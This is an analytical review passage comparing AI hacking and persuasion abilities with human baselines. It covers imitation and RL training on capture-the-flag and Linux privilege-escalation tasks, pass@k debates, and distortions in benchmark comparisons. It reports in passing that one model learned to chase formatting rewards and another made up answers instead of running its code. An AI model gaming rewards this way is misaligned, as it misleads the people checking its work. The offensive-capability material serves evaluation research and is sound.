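For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 solutions to hacking puzzles that contestants had published between 2017 and 2025. Most of the puzzles no longer exist in working form, so the researchers had one language model play the contestant and another imitate the computer. The second model could see the human solution and give small hints. The researchers kept only the attempts that ended with the correct flag, and fine-tuned models on 9,464 of them.

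CTF-Dojo got almost the same improvement from 486 examples, about a twentieth as many. Its puzzles ran on real software, so every example contained commands that had actually been run and the responses to them.

Imitation therefore worked much better for hacking than for persuasion. A likely reason is that a captured flag proves an attack worked, while a large change of opinion doesn't prove that the persuader was good. These experiments were not pure imitation, though, because keeping only successful attempts is a simple way of rewarding results.

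Neither experiment shows a model trained by imitation far outperforming the model it imitates. DeepSeek-V3, which generated all of Cyber-Zero's examples and some of CTF-Dojo's, solved 98 of the same 323 test puzzles (30.3%). Cyber-Zero's best model solved 108, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gains were also uneven, and the trained model still solved only 7 of 40 puzzles from professional contests.

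Another weakness of published solutions as training material is that they usually leave out the dead ends. Zhuo and colleagues added failed attempts and changes of plan for this reason. Normann and colleagues tested a similar idea by having a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, produce examples with and without access to the answer. Models trained to imitate the examples made without the answer succeeded 73.2% of the time in practice environments, compared with 65.2% for models trained to imitate the examples made with it. Models seem to learn more from examples that include the search for an answer than from examples that work toward a known one.

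### What reinforcement learning added

Normann and colleagues trained their model to start from an ordinary user's account on a Linux computer and gain full administrator control by finding a weakness in the computer's setup. They tested it ten times on each of 12 computers, with a limit of 20 rounds, each made up of one reply from the model and the commands in it.

Imitation training accounted for most of the improvement, raising the number of successes from 49 to 95 out of 120. RL then raised it to 112. Eleven of the 17 extra successes came from two machines, on which the model had tended to run out of rounds before RL because it tried too few passwords or was too slow to finish a longer attack. RL seems to have made the model quicker and more thorough with methods it could already use.

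The human result comes from an earlier study of the same 12 machines, in which one penetration tester with seven years of experience succeeded on about 75%, or nine of them. The untrained model did worse than the tester, the imitating model did about as well, and the RL model did better. One would expect this pattern if imitation stopped at the human level and RL went past it.

But there are several reasons to doubt that explanation. A score of nine out of 12 has a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 91%, and a different professional might have scored much higher or lower. The tester could use the internet and any tools they liked, but spent only about five minutes on each machine. The model had also practised on ten of the 12 weaknesses, in versions with different passwords, files and programs.

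Most importantly, the model had imitated attacks by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which succeeded in 99.2% of runs, not attacks by people of that standard. Even after RL, it succeeded less often than DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experiment therefore shows that RL recovered skill that imitation had failed to pass on, but not that RL took the model beyond the one it imitated.

The small model did worst on the one type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training. It identified the weakness in all ten runs but succeeded in only two. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, succeeded in all ten. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model lacked the necessary knowledge of the software, and that RL could not supply it.

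More RL did not help either. Performance in practice environments with unfamiliar details peaked after 200 to 400 training steps and then fell, while success on the training tasks stayed high. The drop was largest, from 90% to 75%, when training included a reward bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. The model had learned to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work.

The gain in the code-breaking experiment is larger but harder to interpret. Muzsai and colleagues give the starting score as 35% in their text and 10% in their tables. Before training, the model often wrote a correct program and then made up an answer instead of running it. RL corrected much of this within the first 50 steps, and the share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. The share of attempts that solved the problem rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% during training.

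The model improved much less on picoCTF puzzles. It solved at most 10% before training and between 8% and 18% after, depending on how it was trained. These puzzles were a poor test of transfer because 95 of the 120 came with files that the agent could not handle well.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares one security model before and after RL. After RL, the model scored 6.0 points higher on identifying types of software weakness and 2.4 points lower on a test of security knowledge. Neither was a hacking task, but the results also suggest that RL improves how a model uses its knowledge more than it adds to that knowledge.

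### Pass@k, and whether RL only sharpens existing skill

A wider dispute about RL turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ* on each independent attempt, its expected score on *m* problems is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a base model solves an easier problem 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier one 80% of the time and never solves the harder one.

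| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The RL version looks almost four times as good as the base model with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the RL version still solves only one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. RL models solved more problems when *k* was small, but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. In another experiment, training raised the success rate of single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved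 within 256 attempts.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning or luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. They found at least one sound argument for most of the problems. On one test, they found one for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

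Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions. They conclude that the RL methods they tested make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Training a model to copy a stronger one did increase the range of problems it could solve. In hacking, Cyber-Zero's fine-tuned models likewise outperformed the original models at every *k* from 1 to 5, though five attempts are too few to show whether the originals would overtake them with more attempts.

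*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum introduces tasks in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could matter because RL cannot reward a success that never happens. When Muzsai and colleagues included hard puzzles in training, correct answers were so rare that the model ended up optimizing for the small rewards for correct formatting. A model that has first mastered easier tasks may succeed at harder ones often enough to learn from them, and so learn to solve problems that its base model would almost never solve.

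Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would have this effect. They also suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many steps to discover anything new. Hacking agents do that, but the study did not include hacking tasks. Muzsai and colleagues stopped at eight attempts, so their results don't show whether their RL model would still lead at 100.

### Why sharpening could be enough

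Even if Yue and colleagues are right, RL could still take a model past human experts. The base model's limit is whatever it can produce in many attempts, which may be well above what any one person can do. Current RL methods are also far from reaching that limit. In the mathematics experiments, RL models scored more than 40 points lower in a single attempt than the base model did in 256 attempts.

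Sharpening matters most in long attacks, where small gains on each step multiply. In the earlier example of 32 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time has about a 1% chance of completing the attack even once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 98%, the model completes about half of its attempts without having learned any new step.

The complete attack might still be new. If no person could have carried it out, it would be evidence against a best-author ceiling, but not against a best-combination ceiling, because every step was already in the training text. The techniques reported on Zero Energy may have been recombinations of this kind. AISI could learn more by giving GPT-5.6 Sol, or an Astra model without its RL training, many more attempts at the individual steps.

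How much this difference matters to an attacker depends on the target. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws can run a model 1,000 times in private and keep whatever works, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. With enough attempts, a base model might do as well as one trained with RL. RL has most clearly improved success in the first few attempts, which matters far more on a network with people watching, where each failed attempt risks exposing the intruder.

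## Which human baseline matters, and what distorts the comparisons

In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, a small model trained with reinforcement learning broke into more Linux computers than a professional tester did. A layperson would have set a much lower baseline, and a team of specialists given a week would probably have set a higher one. The right baseline depends on what someone wants to learn about the model.

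### Which baseline answers which question

A bank worried that models will replace ordinary scammers should compare them with a typical professional scammer. Criminals have a reason to switch if a model does about as well and costs less. None of the experiments used working scammers. The phishing studies mostly used security experts or communications professionals, and the week-long messaging study used university staff with six hours of training.

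A lay baseline is appropriate when the worry is instead that a model will help people with no experience. If the model is no more persuasive than a random adult, a novice gains little from it except the ability to produce more messages.

To find out whether a model outdoes an elite attacker, researchers need to compare it with the best individual or team, working with their own tools, enough time and a strong reason to succeed. An average over professionals is a poor substitute, since the best person in the university penetration test scored almost twice the professionals' average.

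The hardest question is whether a model exceeds what its training text contains. Answering it would require comparing the model with the combined knowledge of all experts, which no contest can do. Pooling even ten people makes the human baseline much higher. In the penetration test, the ten professionals together found far more flaws than the best agent.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses groups of experts as the baseline in its definition of superintelligence. The experts and the AI face the same tasks under the same constraints, and the AI's margin on each type of task is

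$$m=\frac{q_A-q_H}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *q_A* and *q_H* are the average scores of the AI and the experts, *s* is the standard deviation of the gap between them from task to task, and *N* is the number of tasks. The AI passes if *m* reaches a threshold such as 2. This tests whether a lead is real, not whether it is large. If the AI leads by 1 point on average and *s* is 10 points, it fails with 100 tasks (*m* = 1) but passes with 400 (*m* = 2).

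### Percentiles as a definition of "superhuman"

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that rates AI systems by the share of people they outperform. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

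The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out people who can't write English. That line is harder to draw in hacking. CAI, the best agent in the first contest run by Petrov and Volkov, would be Expert among all registered teams but only Competent among those that solved at least one puzzle. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, although their own rule requires a comparison with people who can draw.

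*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework also from Google DeepMind, proposes a much broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That is reasonable for general abilities such as memory and reasoning, but it would be a poor baseline for specialist skills. If one adult in 1,000 can break into a company network, an agent worse than everyone who can could still reach the 99.9th percentile.

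The top level has a further problem, because nobody can test a model against everyone. Suppose a model beats all *n* people in a random sample. The largest share of the population that could still be better than the model, at 95% confidence, is

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model beats everyone in a random sample of ten people, up to 26% of the population could still be better than it, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 275, the number of human persuaders in the first two experiments with debaters, the figure is 1.1%. A model would have to beat 299 randomly chosen people without a loss to establish that it is at the 99th percentile, and no sample could establish that it is at the 100th. Burnell and colleagues also note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify.

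Researchers can get a stronger result by making assumptions about how skill varies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* estimates that a new persuader from any of the groups in those two experiments would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. But this relies on the researchers' estimate of how much skill varies within each group, which could miss a rare, exceptionally gifted persuader.

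A percentile also does not show how large a lead is, and "outperforms 100% of humans" does not specify whether people may work together. Superhuman skill at one task does not imply superintelligence, a term that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. A specific description such as "more persuasive than the debaters in typed chat" is therefore more useful than "superhuman".

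### What researchers should report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI companies should publish about tests of dangerous abilities. They wrote the standard for chemical and biological tests, but say that many of the same considerations apply to cybersecurity. A report that uses a human baseline should give:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them
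- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between their test and the AI's
- the time and tools they had, what motivated them, and how long they typically took.

A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models can hide a worrying level of ability, because those models keep improving too.

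In a 2025 position paper on human baselines, Wei and colleagues criticize model reports that claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the people were. They also say that many baselines use too few people, and recommend calculating the necessary number in advance. They warn that researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores less comparable.

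Companies follow such advice unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. A well-reported baseline can still be weak. The report on the penetration test includes nearly everything on the list, but only ten professionals took part.

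### The comparisons side by side

As before, "matches" in this table means only that the researchers found no clear difference.

| Comparison | Human baseline | Incentive, time and tools | The AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in short debates | 300 lay participants | Flat fee; ten minutes of writing | Exceeds with personal data, matches without |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a quiz | 354 lay persuaders | Payment for success; typed chat | Exceeds |
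| DeepSeek v3 in a quiz | Lay persuaders from the Claude study | Payment for success; typed chat | Matches overall, exceeds for wrong answers |
| r/ChangeMyView experiment | Forum users | Unpaid; own choice of posts | Exceeds the average comment |
| OpenAI's test on the same forum | Writers of persuasive replies | Unpaid; one written reply | Exceeds most replies |
| Llama in Oxford-style debates | 20 experienced debaters | Six turns per debate | Matches |
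| 2026 policy chats, laypeople | 132 random, 87 selected | Bonuses; practice for the selected group | Exceeds |
| 2026 policy chats, debaters | 56 debaters, 43 later coached | Bonuses; 8 to 16 hours of paid preparation | Exceeds, but matches at human length and speed |
| 2026 chats, canvassers | 19 on policy, 18 on donations | £140 an hour; no paid preparation | Exceeds |
| IBM phishing test | Professional hackers | One email | Matches |
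| GPT-4 phishing, 2023 | People using expert guidelines | 112 participants in the study | Below |
| Spear phishing, 2024 | Human experts | One email for the whole group | Matches |
| Phishing from a colleague's account | Communications professionals | About 9,000 employees in the trial | Matches overall |
| German university phishing | One security researcher | Seven minutes per email | Below |
| Hoxhunt phishing | Red team of undisclosed size | Simulated attacks on clients' staff | Below in 2023, exceeds in 2025 |
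| Week of text messages | University staff | Six hours of training; part of their job | Exceeds |
| AI vs. Humans | 152 human teams that scored | 48 hours | Exceeds most, below the best |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 3,994 teams that scored | Five days | Exceeds most, below the best |
| Claude in picoCTF | 10,460 teams, mainly school pupils | Beginners' puzzles | Exceeds most, below the best |
| Claude in PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier | Expert teams | Expert puzzles | Below the leading teams |
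| AICrypto | Human experts | Practical cryptography puzzles | Below |
| University hacking contest | 41 people, mostly undergraduates | 24 hours; an AI assistant | Exceeds all but one team |
| NeuroGrid | 958 human-only teams | 72 hours | Exceeds the average, below the best |
| BSidesSF | 687 other teams | Open contest | Matches the best |
| Codegate final | 20 qualified teams | Two days | Below most |
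| Penetration test | Ten professionals | Flat $2,000; ten hours | Exceeds nine of ten |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Individual bug hunters | Payment for valid reports | Exceeds on reputation points |
| Breaking into Linux machines | One penetration tester | About five minutes per machine; any tools | Matches |

The AI Cyber Challenge, Anthropic's searches with Mythos and AISI's simulated networks are left out because no group of people is known to have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

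### Distortions that favour the AI

People who don't try hard set a low baseline. The coached debaters earned about £267 each in bonuses for persuading, whereas the penetration testers received $2,000 regardless of what they found.

Casual entrants lower the human average in open hacking contests. A Hack The Box press release obscures this by reporting the NeuroGrid solve rate for all human teams that solved at least one puzzle as the rate for "top human-only teams".

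Choosing tasks that suit the agents also raises their rank, as it did in Palisade's first contest.

If solutions to a test are in the training data, a model can repeat them instead of solving the problem. Researchers can leak a test themselves by typing its questions into a public chatbot. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items this way within a year. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tests for this reason.

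Hidden human help gives the AI credit for people's decisions. The size of this effect is unknown in NeuroGrid and on HackerOne, but a few expert hints were enough to change the winner of the university hacking contest.

Scores that ignore false alarms favour agents that report many of them. In the penetration test, Lin and colleagues gave points for valid findings and deducted none for invalid ones. The best agent had two invalid submissions and finished 5.2 points ahead of Participant 2, who had none. A penalty of 3 points for each invalid submission, the weight of one medium-severity flaw, would have put that agent third and dropped the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS from seventh to tenth. Such a penalty makes sense for a client whose staff must check every report, but matters less to a criminal, who can try each supposed flaw and move on.

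Attacks are easier for anyone when there are no defenders, and this probably helps conspicuous agents more than careful people. But none of these comparisons measured how often defenders catch agents and people attacking the same network.

### Distortions that hide what an AI can do

A weak scaffold can make a capable model look incompetent. Petrov and Volkov give two examples. Meta's researchers reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two sets of tests involving memory errors, and Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On a set of hacking puzzles, the reported success rate for GPT-4o was at most 40% until researchers at Palisade spent five weeks improving the scaffold and reached 92%.

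A refusal has the same effect, and refusals account for some of the zero scores on the university network.

The strongest agents may also be missing from these contests. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents to its first contest, and none accepted. CAI's developers, who had the best result, had contacted Palisade themselves. The agents' ranks reflect only those that volunteered, so they may understate what the best available systems could have done.

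Published research often tests old models too. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in thousands of papers with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers did not give a test date, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

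Those papers cover fields such as medicine, law and education, so the numbers do not apply directly to persuasion or hacking. But the same study also found reporting problems that affect any field. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A reader could easily mistake a weak result for one old model in one setting for a limit on all models.

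### Time, copies and scoring rules

Two sides given the same number of hours can do different amounts of work. ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.82 sub-agents at once, so it did roughly 28 hours of agent work in ten hours. Running agents in parallel is an unfair advantage in a test of individual skill, but a real attacker would have it too.

Human teams can also divide the work, which may put a single agent at a disadvantage against a large group. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, or about 2.3 per team. Working longer doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues found no correlation between the time professionals spent actively typing and their success, though with a sample of ten they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

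Scoring rules can favour either agents or humans. Breaking ties by speed helps agents, and so does a leaderboard that rewards the number of reports. Giving no credit for an unfinished attack hurts contestants that complete most of the steps but not the last, as agents often do on long tasks.

The size of most of these distortions is unknown, so nobody can correct the ranking for them, but their direction still helps in judging a result. The AI's win over the debaters is more convincing because the debaters chose the policy positions, prepared in advance and had money at stake. The AI's loss to the security researcher in Germany is weaker evidence about leading models because small models wrote the emails.

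### The disappearing unaided baseline

Hack The Box runs an annual contest for companies' security teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%), according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. In total, 54 teams had 93 agent accounts.

Those teams may not owe their high rank to agents. Skilled teams may have adopted agents sooner, and a rich company can afford both good hackers and good software. Either explanation would produce the same pattern even if the agents had no effect. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) quotes Hack The Box's warning that the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

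The agents' recorded contribution is not enough to tell how much they helped their teams. They submitted 4.2% of all flags and earned 4.6% of the points, but their share within the leading teams could have been much higher. They may also have helped find flags that people submitted. On the other hand, Pogorelec reports that only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so some of the 17 teams may have had an agent that did nothing. A fair test would give an agent to a random half of the teams willing to use one and compare the two halves' scores.

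Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that solved everything rose from 2 to 15. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause of the faster solves, but the puzzles, the entrants and their other tools changed too.

The count probably also understates how many people used AI, because it misses anyone who asked a chatbot for help or ran an agent from a personal account. The eight top teams without an agent account may therefore have used AI too. Every team at Pwn2Own Berlin used language models that year.

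Researchers can still recruit people to work without AI, as NeuroGrid did, but they have to make sure those people don't use it. The best hackers may also have little interest in a contest that bans their usual tools. Researchers can instead keep using results from before AI tools were common, but only for tasks that people attempted then.

Losing the unaided baseline matters less for some decisions than for others. Morris and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative. The same reasoning applies to a company choosing between an agent and a human tester. But a team that uses AI can't serve as the baseline for the imitation ceiling, because its score includes a model's work. If an agent ties with such a team, it may be because both were running much the same system.
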